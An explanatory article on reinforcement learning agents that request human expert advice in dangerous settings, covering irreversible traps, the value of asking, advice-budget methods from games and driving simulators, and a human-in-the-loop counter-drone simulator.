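# Reinforcement learning agents that ask a human expert for advice in dangerous settings such as military field operations

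## Why an agent in the field would ask instead of explore

In reinforcement learning, a program learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. This is a poor way to learn in surgery, in rescue work or on a battlefield, where one wrong action can wreck an expensive machine or kill someone. One solution, which researchers have worked on since the 1990s, is to let the program ask a human expert for advice before it acts.

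Researchers call the learning program the agent. Sutton and Barto explain the other basic terms in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Suppose an army runs an unmanned scout vehicle back and forth between two posts. The state is whatever information the vehicle's software has about its situation, such as its position, fuel and camera picture. An action is something the vehicle can do next, such as turning left at a fork. After each action the agent receives a number called the reward, and its only aim is to maximize the total reward over the long run. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward, so a junction that gives no reward can still have a high value because a good road leaves from it.

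The same idea applies to actions. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, write the value of taking action *a* in state *s* as

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \Pr(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

which is the immediate reward plus the value of wherever the action may lead, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The factor γ controls how much later rewards count. The agent usually knows neither the rewards nor the probabilities, so it has to estimate. In Q-learning, a classic algorithm, it starts with guesses. After every step it moves one guess part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action now open to it. The guess that moves is the one for the action it has just taken. About a road it has never driven, the agent learns nothing.

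A reinforcement learning agent must explore, which means taking actions with uncertain results to learn what they do. A common method is to take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with some small probability. If the results depend partly on chance, the agent has to try each action many times to estimate its value well. Sutton and Barto contrast this with supervised learning, in which somebody supplies examples labelled with the correct answer. They doubt that anyone can supply correct examples for every situation an agent will meet, and argue that in uncharted territory it must learn from its own experience. An agent that asks an expert gets some labelled answers, as in supervised learning.

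### When a mistake is permanent

An algorithm can explore by favouring the states it has visited least, but this assumes that the agent can always recover from a bad result. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls this assumption ergodicity, meaning that a suitable policy can eventually take the agent from any state to any other. Most physical systems do not satisfy it, because the machine would break long before the agent finished exploring.

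A trap is a state from which the agent can never recover its earlier prospects, such as the destruction of its vehicle. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two states. In the starting state, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time and leaves the agent where it is. Action *b* moves the agent permanently to a state where the reward is always 0, so the agent should never take *b*. In a twin environment, *a* and *b* swap roles. An agent that does not know which environment it is in has no safe first move, and a cleverer algorithm would not help, because the agent can only find out by acting. Researchers measure the damage as regret, which is how much worse the agent did than a chosen standard, here the best policy. In at least one of the twin environments, regret grows in proportion to time.

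Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and say that nearly all of learning theory assumes it away, explicitly or implicitly. Some work assumes there are no traps. Some resets the agent to its starting point at intervals, as a video game does. Less obviously, some work scores the agent only against the best it could still do from its current state. An agent in Hell then scores perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Kosoy points out that algorithms with guarantees of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

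Knowing the odds does not remove the problem either, because the agent usually maximizes an average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80, so an agent that maximizes the average per trip goes through the crowd. It has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 such trips. Its expected lifetime earnings are roughly 8,900 points, which a robot on the safe route exceeds with its 112th delivery.

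Training does not always teach an agent to avoid bets that pay off on average but lose money for most players. Baumann and colleagues tested agents on a betting game in which the player's stake grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. If every player stakes everything each round, the average over all possible games rises 5% a round, but almost every player goes broke. Agents trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, bet less recklessly than that but still finished with less than they started with.

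### Ways of telling an agent what to do

Kosoy argues for bringing in a person because, for any task people can already do, somebody has the knowledge the agent lacks. Writing all of that knowledge down as a formal specification is hard because much of it is intuitive, so it is easier to have the person there while the agent learns.

A person can help the agent in different ways. The simplest is to recommend an action before the agent takes one. Najar and Chetouani call this a contextual instruction, and "advice" will mostly mean this from here on. In a demonstration, the person carries out the task and the agent learns from the record. In a rating, the person scores what the agent did or picks the better of two runs. In an intervention, the person takes the controls or corrects the agent, whether or not it asked. These call for different skills. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning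 Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, notes that a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson can still say which of two flights looked better. They also differ in timing, which matters a good deal in a minefield because a rating comes only after the agent has acted.

A human can teach an agent to avoid an accident by blocking the action that would cause it. In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) use a small grid with a goal worth 1 and lava pits worth −200. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the human keeps it on its square and sends it a penalty at least as bad as the lava's. The agent becomes less likely to try again, and it gets no sign that a person was involved. But somebody has to check every step, which was so much work that Abel and colleagues wrote programs to play the human. This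 substitution is common in the field, so reported gains from "expert advice" may have come from a program rather than a person.

*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, sorts interventions by who decides when they happen. In the human-gated setting, a person watches the system and decides when to step in. HG-DAgger, a method for autonomous driving, works this way: a driver takes over whenever the car gets into an unsafe state, and the car learns from the corrections. In the robot-gated setting, the system decides when to ask for help. ThriftyDAgger does so when the current state is unfamiliar or failure looks likely, within a limit on how often it may ask.

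Human-gated methods demand a lot of human attention because a person must monitor the entire training loop, as *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) points out. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object off the table and can do nothing more until someone picks it up. They built agents that call for help themselves. Such an agent can still fail if it does not notice that it needs help, just as a watched agent can fail when the person looks away. As late as October 2026, *UniIntervene++* (2026) described leading human-in-the-loop robot learning systems as generally leaving both the monitoring and the timing of interventions to the operator.

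The phrase "human in the loop" means different things in machine learning and weapons policy. In machine learning it covers everything above, and *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) extends it to the whole life of a system, from the person who writes the reward function to the one who decides to deploy. In weapons policy it concerns an operator's control over how a weapon identifies, tracks and engages a target, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates it with the Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category. The 2023 text of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as War on the Rocks observes, does not contain the words "human in the loop". The directive also does not cover unarmed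 platforms such as the scout vehicle.

### What an answer is worth

In an example with invented numbers, the scout can reach the next post by a detour worth 4 points or a shortcut worth 10. The shortcut has a 10% chance of containing a mine, and hitting it carries a penalty of 100 points. An operator has seen the morning's aerial pictures and knows whether the mine is there. Asking the operator carries a penalty of 1 point, because it delays the scout and the radio signal may give away its position.

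| What the agent does | No mine (90%) | Mine (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the detour | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tries the shortcut without asking | 10 | −100 | −1 |
| Asks an operator who is always right | 9 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Asks an operator who is right 90% of the time, and always obeys | 8.4 | −7.4 | 6.82 |

Exploring earns an average of −1 point, while the detour earns 4. If the expert's answer is always correct, the agent takes the shortcut nine times in ten and the detour otherwise. It then averages 9.4 points, or 8.4 after the 1-point deduction for asking. Before the deduction, this is 5.4 points more than the detour alone, so asking is worthwhile whenever the deduction is less than 5.4 points.

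The textbook section *The Value of Information and Control* defines the value of a piece of information as the reward an agent would get from its best plan with the information, minus the reward from its best plan without it. The agent should give up no more reward than this to get the information, and a less reliable version of the same information is never worth more. The value is never negative if the agent can ignore what it hears, and it is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer.

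So asking can be a waste even when the danger is real. With a 1-point penalty for asking and the other numbers unchanged, a question is worthwhile when the chance of a mine is between about 1% and 83%. Below that range the agent may as well drive on, and above it the detour is clearly right without asking. The answer is worth most, nearly 5.7 points, when the chance is about 5.5% and the two roads look equally good. All this assumes that the agent knows the chance. If its software puts the risk at one in a thousand when it is really one in ten, the vehicle drives straight on without asking the operator. I expect most of the practical difficulty to be in estimating the risk.

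The calculation also changes if the vehicle will use the road again. Suppose the shortcut is either mined or clear for good, and 20 trips lie ahead. Trying the shortcut once is now worth 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 100 = 170 on average, against 80 for twenty detours, because the agent can use what it learns on every later trip. An agent that counts only average reward would choose the shortcut over the detours, and one vehicle in ten would blow up. Asking once is better still, at 187. An army might accept the gamble if the penalty of 100 stood for the loss of a truck, but that penalty is too small if people would be killed.

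### What the agent gives up by asking

The penalty of 1 for asking is a simplification. Wan and colleagues find that human judgments come closest to a task's real aim but are also costly and sparse, and an operator with twenty vehicles has little attention for each. Many experiments therefore set an advice budget, a limit on how many times an agent may receive advice. The operator may not reply at all, especially under fire, as drone crews in Ukraine often are. A scout that asks, hears nothing and takes the detour ends up with 3. With these numbers, asking still beats taking the detour without asking if a perfect answer comes back more than about 19% of the time, provided waiting adds no further penalty.

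Bad advice does more harm than missing advice. If the operator is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is a mine, and the agent always obeys, asking is worth 6.82, down from 8.4. False alarms occur on 9% of trips and lose 6 points each because the vehicle takes an unnecessary detour. Missed mines occur on only 1% of trips but account for about two thirds of the loss. At an accuracy of about 72%, asking is worth no more than the detour, and below that an obedient agent would do better not to ask. Being free to ignore the operator makes no difference until accuracy drops below about 66%, when asking is already worth less than the detour.

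A person with only rough knowledge can still rule out the worst actions. Abel and colleagues consider a person who estimates every action's value to within β and blocks any action that looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking one. The best action is never blocked, because its value is underestimated by at most β and any rival's is overestimated by at most β. Any action that is allowed has a true value within 4β of the best. This gives the scout only modest protection, because if the operator's estimates can be off by 26 points, the block may let the vehicle drive onto a mine.

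An agent that can ask for advice may come to depend on it. A scout that asks at the same fork every day for a year is in effect remotely controlled, with a delay. Ideally, the agent would follow the pattern that *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes for HIL-SERL, a method for training robots on real hardware, where people intervene often at the start and less as the robot improves. Misassigned credit can prevent this. If a person takes over and finishes the job, an agent that credits the success to its own earlier actions learns to repeat the mistakes that led to the takeover. The same paper mentions TORL-VLA, a system that withholds this credit, and recommends recording takeovers, corrections, audits and approvals separately, because otherwise one intervention can count as safety, training data and evidence of autonomy at once.

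The hardest loss to estimate is that of discoveries nobody would have suggested. Suppose the example also included a dry riverbed that is worth 15 points and appears on no map. The operator recommends familiar roads, so an agent that only follows advice never earns more than 10 points on a trip and never learns that it could have. Retzlaff and colleagues note that reinforcement learning sometimes produces novel and unanticipated strategies, but an agent does not find these by following advice.

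Developers commonly train agents in simulation, where a vehicle can hit a thousand mines without real damage, and move them to the real world once they perform well enough. But the simulation includes the riverbed only if someone has surveyed it, and mines only where someone thought to put them. Kosoy doubts that a simulation can reflect all the intricacies of the physical world. Plaut and colleagues add that a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in use that no laboratory prepared it for, and that models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Forestry is a civilian case with similar terrain. According to Retzlaff and colleagues, researchers have thoroughly explored robot operation there in simulation, but problems of robustness and security have kept real-world applications few.

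## Learning with a limited budget of advice

Researchers have mostly studied how to ration advice in simulated games, where a wrong move harms no one and they can repeat the same lesson hundreds of times. They call the learning agent the student and the expert the teacher, though the teacher is usually another program.

In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) trained an agent to play a game well, froze its policy and had it teach a beginner. The teacher could see the student's state and the action the student took, but not what the student had learned. It could recommend the action it would have taken itself up to *n* times. In the arcade game Pac-Man, *n* was 1,000, about half the moves in one well-played game, and the student trained for 1,000 games. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, *n* was 100.

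The student treated advice as lucky exploration. It took the recommended action, received the reward and updated its estimates as usual. If a student starts with high estimates for every action, the advised action soon looks worse than untried ones, so the student tries those instead. Torrey and Taylor therefore started their students with low estimates.

### When the teacher chooses the moment

The simplest rule, early advising, spends the whole budget on the first *n* states. This makes sense if the student is most ignorant at the beginning and all states matter equally. In Pac-Man they don't, because most moves are trivial and a few lose the game. Importance advising saves the budget for states where the choice of action makes a large difference. Torrey and Taylor measured this with the teacher's own estimates:

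$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The teacher gives advice only when *I(s)* reaches a threshold *t*. In a corridor with no ghosts nearby, every move leads to about the same score, so *I(s)* is close to zero.

Advice is wasted when the student already knows the right move in an important state. Under a third rule, mistake correcting, the student announces each move in advance, and the teacher gives advice only if the state is important and the move is wrong. In predictive advising, the teacher predicts the student's next move instead of being told it, using a classifier trained after every game on the student's recent moves.

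Torrey and Taylor expected advice to speed up learning without changing the final score, so they compared the areas under the learning curves. They gave the Pac-Man students one of two descriptions of the game. An agent eventually averages about 2,600 points a game with the cruder description and about 3,800 with the better one. All four advising rules helped when teacher and student shared the crude description. When they shared the better one, the improvement from early advising over no advice was not statistically significant, but the other three rules still helped. Importance advising was slightly ahead of early advising, and mistake correcting was ahead of both. Predictive advising came close to mistake correcting in Pac-Man, where the classifier usually predicted about 80% of moves correctly. In Mountain Car it predicted about half, and predictive advising had little or no advantage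 over early advising.

A teacher can help a student that will eventually outperform it. In Pac-Man, teachers using the crude description of the game helped students using the better one learn faster, provided the teachers saved their advice for the students' mistakes, and the students went on to outscore them. This is encouraging for military operators, whose advice may help an agent that ends up better than they are.

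The results for importance advising are somewhat optimistic, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each teacher and reported the best. The budget also doesn't count the work of watching the student. In one Pac-Man setting, the best mistake-correcting teacher spread its 1,000 corrections over 100 games of up to 2,000 moves each, so it may have checked as many as 200,000 moves. A program can do this easily, but Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, had human teachers in mind. They proposed that student and teacher jointly decide when to give advice, so that the teacher could pay less attention. They tested this in Pac-Man too.

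### Calculating what a question is worth

If the student decides when to ask, nobody has to watch it all the time, but it has to estimate the value of an answer before receiving it. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, proposed calculating that value. A research centre sponsored by the US Army's vehicle laboratory, TARDEC, supported the work, which was intended for agents such as robotic vehicles whose operators are tired or busy.

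The agent starts with a probability distribution μ over the worlds it might be in and works out the policy π that does best on average across them. It then considers a question *q* and a possible answer *o*. The answer would change the distribution to μ′ and the best policy to π′. The gain from that answer in the current state *s* is

$$\text{Gain}(q,o) = \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu'}\big[V_M^{\pi'}(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\mu'}\big[V_M^{\pi}(s)\big]$$

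where *V* is the value of following a policy in world *M*. The agent averages the gain over all possible answers, weighted by how likely it considers each one, and subtracts the query cost. It asks the question with the highest result, provided the result is above zero.

Both terms use the new distribution μ′, and the scout vehicle example shows why. Suppose the chance of a mine on the shortcut is 5%. Without asking, the vehicle's best plan is the shortcut, worth 4.5 points on average. If the operator reports a mine, the shortcut is worth −100 and the detour is worth 4, so switching to the detour gains 104 points. Comparing the detour's 4 with the earlier average of 4.5 would wrongly show a loss of half a point. The operator reports a mine 5% of the time, and an all-clear leaves the plan unchanged, so the question is worth 5.2 points on average, before any deduction for asking.

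Cohn and colleagues tested the method in two tiny simulated worlds. In one, a grid of nine squares, the agent could ask where an action leads. A question picked at random gained 0.382 points on average, while one picked using expected myopic gain gained 0.715. The best single question, chosen with hindsight, gained 0.740.

The method is called myopic because it assumes that the answer is the last thing the agent will learn. If the agent will learn more later, the method overestimates what the question is worth. In the smaller world, it estimated the question's value at 0.0212 points, but when the agent unexpectedly received two more random pieces of information, the question added only 0.0121 points. An agent relying on the estimate would have been willing to give up 75% more points for the operator's time than the question was worth.

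Cohn and colleagues also tried a rule that makes the agent delay its question until the answer could change its next action. This raised the gain in the grid from 0.715 to 0.869, because the agent no longer asked about squares it never reached. It made no difference for questions about rewards. The rule suits an operator who replies at once, since a scout that doesn't ask until it reaches the fork has to stand there until the answer comes.

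The calculation is also demanding, because for each question the agent has to consider many possible answers and plan again for each. In a related problem, the agent sees its reward only if it accepts a penalty for looking. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Leike and colleagues, 2020) found that computing the long-term value of looking is intractable even in multi-armed bandits, where the agent only chooses repeatedly among a few options and has no terrain to cross. Cohn and colleagues' agent also accepts whatever the operator tells it, even when that contradicts its own experience, and it was tested with a simulated operator that was always right.

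### Making the question an action with a price

In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Vandenhof (2020), in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, added asking to the list of ordinary actions. In any state the student can move or consult the teacher, and each consultation costs a fixed amount *c*. The student's aim is then to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(r_t - c\,q_t)\right]$$

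where *r* is the reward from the task and *q* is 1 on steps when it asks and 0 otherwise. This needs no separate limit on questions, because a student that asks too often ends up with a lower score.

The student still has to compare the value of asking with the value of an ordinary action. Vandenhof's method, VOE/Q, builds on the classical value of information and uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the values of actions. In the classical version, new information matters only if it would change which action looks best, either by lowering the current best action below the runner-up or by raising another action above the current best. In a maze and in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, VOE/Q did better than the methods Vandenhof compared it with, and the student earned more reward with a teacher than by standard reinforcement learning alone.

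The penalty *c* for each question is hard to set because somebody has to express the operator's time in the same points as the task. If *c* is too low, the student asks constantly. A fixed *c* is also the same on a quiet morning as during an artillery attack, when the operator's attention is far more valuable.

*Value of Information-Enhanced Exploration in Bootstrapped DQN* (Plataniotis, Akasiadis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) applies the underlying idea to the agent's own exploration. Bootstrapped DQN is a deep Q-learning network with several output layers, or heads, that each estimate every action's value separately.

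### Asking when the estimates disagree

Several heads also provide a cheap signal for when to ask. Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, called their version RCMP, short for Requesting Confidence-Moderated Policy advice. The heads start with different random weights. With enough data about a state their estimates converge, and with little data they stay apart. The student can measure the disagreement as the variance across heads *h*, averaged over the available actions *A*:

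$$U(s) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \mathrm{Var}_h\big[Q_h(s,a)\big]$$

With RCMP, the agent asks for advice when *U(s)* is above a threshold and some of the budget is left. In a grid world and the Atari game Pong, RCMP did better than importance advising, advice at random states and no advice.

Disagreement among the student's heads measures missing data, not danger. A student that has followed a bad policy for a long time has plenty of data about it, so its heads can agree on that policy. If the teacher becomes available at that point, the student no longer asks for advice.

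Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2020), in *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty*, tested the case of a teacher who arrives late. The student had 50 moves to reach a goal in GridWorld, a 9 × 9 grid with rooms and pits. Training lasted 100,000 steps, and in one version the teacher was absent for the first 25,000. A student that asked for advice when it was uncertain and one that asked when a state was new to it both failed to learn from the late teacher. Both had settled on a poor policy by the time the teacher arrived.

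Ilhan and colleagues' own method, advice novelty, avoids this by tracking what the teacher has covered. It uses two neural networks. The first, *G*, has fixed random weights and turns each state into a list of numbers. The second, *Ĝ*, learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error is small only for states similar to those it has trained on. The student asks with probability

$$p(s) = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lVert \hat G(s) - G(s)\rVert^2}{\eta}\right)$$

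where η is a constant the designer chooses. Methods based on state novelty train *Ĝ* on every state the student learns from. Ilhan and colleagues train it only on states where the teacher has given advice, so a place the student has visited a thousand times alone still counts as new. They also train it on one state at a time, which makes its error creep up again on states it has not seen for a while, so the student occasionally asks about them again. With this method the student did learn from the late teacher.

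Novelty does not indicate danger either, so the agent asks about a new stretch of harmless road as readily as about a new minefield. The method also needs careful tuning, and a military vehicle cannot repeat a mission until someone finds the right value for the constant η. For five small Atari-style games, Ilhan and colleagues found by trial that the best value ranged from 0.001 to 0.05.

### When more advice makes the student worse

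Ilhan and colleagues gave students a budget of either 5,000 or 50,000 pieces of advice (5% or 50% of all training steps) in the version of GridWorld where the teacher was present from the start. With the smaller budget, every method did reasonably well except asking at random, which was no better than having no teacher. Reaching the goal takes a long unbroken run of good moves, and a student that asks at random keeps leaving the teacher's route.

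With a budget of 50,000, performance collapsed for the student that took advice at every step until the budget ran out. The student that asked when uncertain did slightly worse than it had with the smaller budget, and the advice-novelty student did better. Ilhan and colleagues had tuned these two students for the smaller budget, and both left part of the larger one unspent. The advice-novelty student used more advice than the uncertainty-based one and still scored higher, so the timing of advice mattered as well as the amount.

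Ilhan and colleagues blame the collapse on the student having too little experience with its own policy. The rules of the grid show how this can happen. The student learns from random samples of a memory that holds 10,000 steps. If the teacher picks every move, the memory soon contains only the teacher's route. The teacher takes the shortest path to the goal and never steps into a pit. One move in ten goes in a random direction, but the game does not let a random move end in a pit. So the student has no record of what a pit does. Its network still estimates a value for stepping into one by extrapolating from the surrounding squares, and no experience corrects that estimate. Once the teacher is gone, the student takes the action with the highest estimate, which may be one it has never tried.

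A milder form of the problem appeared in the Atari-style games, where training lasted 1.5 million steps and the advice budget rose from 50,000 to 250,000. In Space Invaders, the area under the learning curve was about 125,000 without a teacher. With the smaller budget, it was about 149,000 for both early advising and state novelty, and 148,000 for advice novelty. With the larger budget, it fell to 124,000, 118,000 and 123,000 respectively, so the extra advice removed the whole benefit, although the final scores barely changed.

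In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, more advice helped some students. The uncertainty-based student's final score rose from about 87 to 102, and the random-asking student's rose from 87 to 100. Asking at random leaves gaps in which the student follows its own policy. Averaged over the five games, the random-asking student's final score was 6% above that of early advising with the small budget and 16% above it with the large one, second only to advice novelty. None of these methods accounts for how much advice is left, and Ilhan and colleagues found no way of spreading it that suited every game.

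A student agent can also learn more from each piece of advice by reusing it. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm*, point out that in a noisy environment, taking an advised action once may not be enough to learn it. Their students chose between exploring, asking for advice and repeating earlier advice, and did significantly better than students that never reused advice.

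### Following the expert for a few steps at a time

Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) address both problems from GridWorld, fragmented advice and too much of it, in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained a car in CARLA, a driving simulator, to cross intersections that have no traffic lights. The car controlled only its acceleration and braking, while a separate program steered it along the route.

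The car's network has several heads and estimates a range of possible outcomes for each action as well as the average. This allows the car to ask for advice for two reasons. The heads' estimates may differ because the situation is unfamiliar, or they may agree that the bad outcomes of the chosen action vary widely, as they would at an intersection where a building hides the crossing traffic. More training reduces the first kind of uncertainty but cannot remove the second. The car compares each measure with that measure's recent values and asks for advice when either is unusually high. A fixed threshold would not work well because the typical values change as the car learns.

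After the car asks for advice, it follows the expert for a set number of steps (the commitment period) and then cannot ask again for a set number of steps (the cooldown). Abouelazm and colleagues argue that correcting a single step of a lane change does not teach the car how to change lanes.

The table shows the share of successful crossings at intersections the car had not seen in training. The advice budget is the share of training during which the car may ask for advice, and the two traffic levels are 75% and 100% of the maximum number of vehicles the simulation allows.

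| Advice during training | Budget | Success at 75% traffic | Success at 100% traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 step of advice, 1 step of cooldown | 50% | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 of cooldown | 25% | 69.4% | 57.7% |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 of cooldown | 50% | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 5 steps of advice, 5 of cooldown | 75% | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| Same, but the car may stop following early | 75% | 72.1% | 59.3% |

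Advice for one step at a time worked about as well as no advice. With the same budget, advice for five steps at a time raised the success rate by 6 to 8 percentage points. In both patterns, the expert controls the agent for at most half of the steps while advice is available, so the improvement probably comes from longer unbroken stretches of advice rather than more advice.

With a budget of 75%, the car did worse than with no expert. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this to the car relying too much on the expert. They recovered most of the loss by letting the car stop following the expert early. At each step of the commitment period, the car estimates the probability that its own action is better than the expert's. It takes over when this probability exceeds a threshold, which falls the longer the car has been following the expert. With a 50% budget, stopping early made the results slightly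 worse.

They also keep the expert's steps and the car's own steps in one memory and score both with the same reward. Some other methods give the expert's actions an artificially high reward, which teaches the agent to copy the expert's mistakes. The expert's share of the memory shrinks as the car asks for advice less often.

These differences are modest compared with the variation between training runs. Abouelazm and colleagues trained each version three times, and each version's results typically varied by about 5 percentage points. In the lighter traffic, even the best version in the table failed at more than a quarter of the crossings because it collided, left the road or ran out of time. The expert was available only during training. In a further test, the trained car braked to a stop whenever the risk looked unusually high, and success in the lighter traffic rose to 76%.

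### If the teacher is a person

The programs that played the expert in the Pac-Man, GridWorld and driving experiments had advantages that a human operator lacks. The driving expert was CARLA's own traffic controller, which knows the position of every vehicle, including those the car cannot see. The GridWorld teacher always knew the shortest path. Torrey and Taylor say that human error is not an important issue in their work because their teachers are agents.

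Importance advising would be hard for a person to carry out as written, because *I(s)* requires a number for every action in every state. A person can say that a junction is dangerous, but not that it scores 200 against a threshold of 175.

*Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a grid with holes and a goal, where a program advised the agent either about every square or only about the holes and the goal, which made up 20% of the squares. The uncertainty of the advice ranged from 0 to 1. Even at 0.8, the agent did better with advice about every square than with no advice. When the advice was fairly certain, covering 20% of the squares worked about as well as covering all of them, and the agent learned some key decisions better, such as those near the goal. If this carries over to people, an operator could mark the few places that matter and leave the rest to the agent. However,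 the program was an idealized adviser because it reported its own uncertainty accurately, whereas people are often confident when they are wrong.

People also change their advice as they get tired or learn more about the task. Ilhan and colleagues assume a teacher with a fixed policy, though they expect that asking repeatedly, as their method does, will help if the policy changes. Abouelazm and colleagues object to human supervisors who step in on their own initiative, because they cannot fully see what the agent is about to do and may interrupt a manoeuvre that would have got it out of trouble. Letting the agent ask for advice partly solves this problem, but the person still has to understand the situation before answering.

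At two seconds per answer, a person would need about half an hour to give the 1,000 pieces of advice in Pac-Man, nearly three hours for the 5,000 in GridWorld, about 28 hours for the 50,000 in the Atari-style games, and about 139 hours for the 250,000. In a simulation that runs for millions of steps, a human teacher is therefore much more likely to give too little advice than too much. But on a real vehicle that makes only a few thousand decisions during training, one diligent operator could easily advise on half of them, the proportion at which the GridWorld student's performance collapsed.

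## Training drones and Army systems with people in the loop

The teachers in Pac-Man and GridWorld were programs, and the worst outcome was a lost game. Researchers at the University of Alberta have tried similar methods on a military problem, with partners including the software company AI Redefined, the Montreal organisation JACOBB and the defence company Thales. They built a simulator in which friendly drones must stop hostile drones from reaching an airport, and in some experiments people taught the agents. The agents never ask for help; either a program gives advice at random moments, or a person watching decides to take over.

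### Stopping a drone before it reaches the airport

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which five friendly drones start near a restricted zone at the airport. One hostile drone starts about 1,000 metres away and flies towards the zone. The friendly team wins if one of its drones gets within 10 metres of the hostile drone and disables it, and loses if the hostile drone enters the zone.

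The top speed is 10 metres per second, so a direct attack takes less than two minutes. A friendly drone that is no faster than its target cannot catch it from behind, so it has to predict where the target is going and meet it there. If the two meet head-on at full speed, they are within range of each other for about a second.

In *A Systematic Approach to Design Real-World Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Arabneydi, Islam and colleagues (2025) specify the sensors. The ground radar has a range of 3,000 metres but covers only a quarter of the horizon at a time, so it has to keep turning. Each friendly drone carries a radar with a range of 500 metres and a camera with a range of 250 metres. A radio receiver can detect a hostile drone up to 2,000 metres away, but only if someone is controlling that drone from the ground.

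Each sensor detects an object in its view 95% of the time and reports the object's position with some error. The ground radar's bearing can be wrong by half a degree, so at full range the reported position can be off by up to 26 metres. That is more than twice the distance at which a friendly drone can disable a target.

The friendly drones can use an electromagnetic pulse, false GPS signals, jamming or hacking. The pulse has a 25% chance of destroying the drone that emits it. Jamming and hacking work only on drones that take commands from a ground station.

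The human operator sees the airport from above, with the drones, the areas their sensors cover and any hostile drone they have detected. To take over a drone, the operator selects it and clicks on the map to set a waypoint, and the drone flies there by the shortest route. The agent regains control when no waypoints remain. The operator can also pause the simulation, or run it at two or five times normal speed.

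Each agent in Islam and colleagues' study has much less information than the operator. Its input is 12 numbers giving the positions of the hostile drone and the restricted zone, relative to the agent, over the last three time steps. It does not see its teammates, and it can only turn one way or the other. The team receives a reward of 1 for disabling the hostile drone and −1 if the drone gets through, and each agent also gets a small reward for moving closer to its target.

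### Replacing some random moves with human ones

Arabneydi and colleagues divide control of the drones into three layers. A human supervisor at the top can override the other two. In the middle layer, a fixed rule assigns each friendly drone the closest enemy. At the bottom, a learned policy steers each drone towards its assigned enemy. The policy takes only that enemy's relative position as input and outputs a direction and a speed. The input stays the same size however many drones there are, so the same policy can fly five or fifty drones.

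The bottom layer learns in three steps, beginning with gathering experience. Most of the time the agent takes the action *g(x)* that its policy recommends in state *x*. With probability ε it explores, and when it explores, a human supplies the action with probability φ:

$$u = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{with probability } 1-\epsilon \\ g(x) + \text{random noise} & \text{with probability } (1-\phi)\,\epsilon \\ \text{the human's action} & \text{with probability } \phi\,\epsilon \end{cases}$$

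If ε is 0.5 and φ is 0.2, the agent follows its policy half the time, adds noise to it 40% of the time and takes the human's action 10% of the time. That is four noisy actions for every human one, which would be unacceptable in a minefield. Since ε shrinks during training, the human's share shrinks too unless φ rises, which the human can influence by choosing when to step in.

In the second step, the agent stores the results in two memories, one for human actions and one for its own. It trains on a mixture of the two, and the designer decides how much comes from each. A simulation produces experience much faster than a person can, so with a single memory the agent would rarely train on a few hundred human actions. Using two memories also guards against the opposite problem from GridWorld, where the teacher's moves could crowd out the student's.

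The third step updates two neural networks. One, the critic, estimates the value *Q* of each action, and the human can add a reward of their own to the one it learns from. The other, the actor, is the policy *g*. For a batch of *n* stored states *x* and actions *u*, training reduces

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\Big(-\beta \sum_{j} Q\big(x_j, g(x_j)\big) + (1-\beta)\sum_{j} \lVert g(x_j)-u_j\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} \lVert g(x_j)\rVert^2\Big)$$

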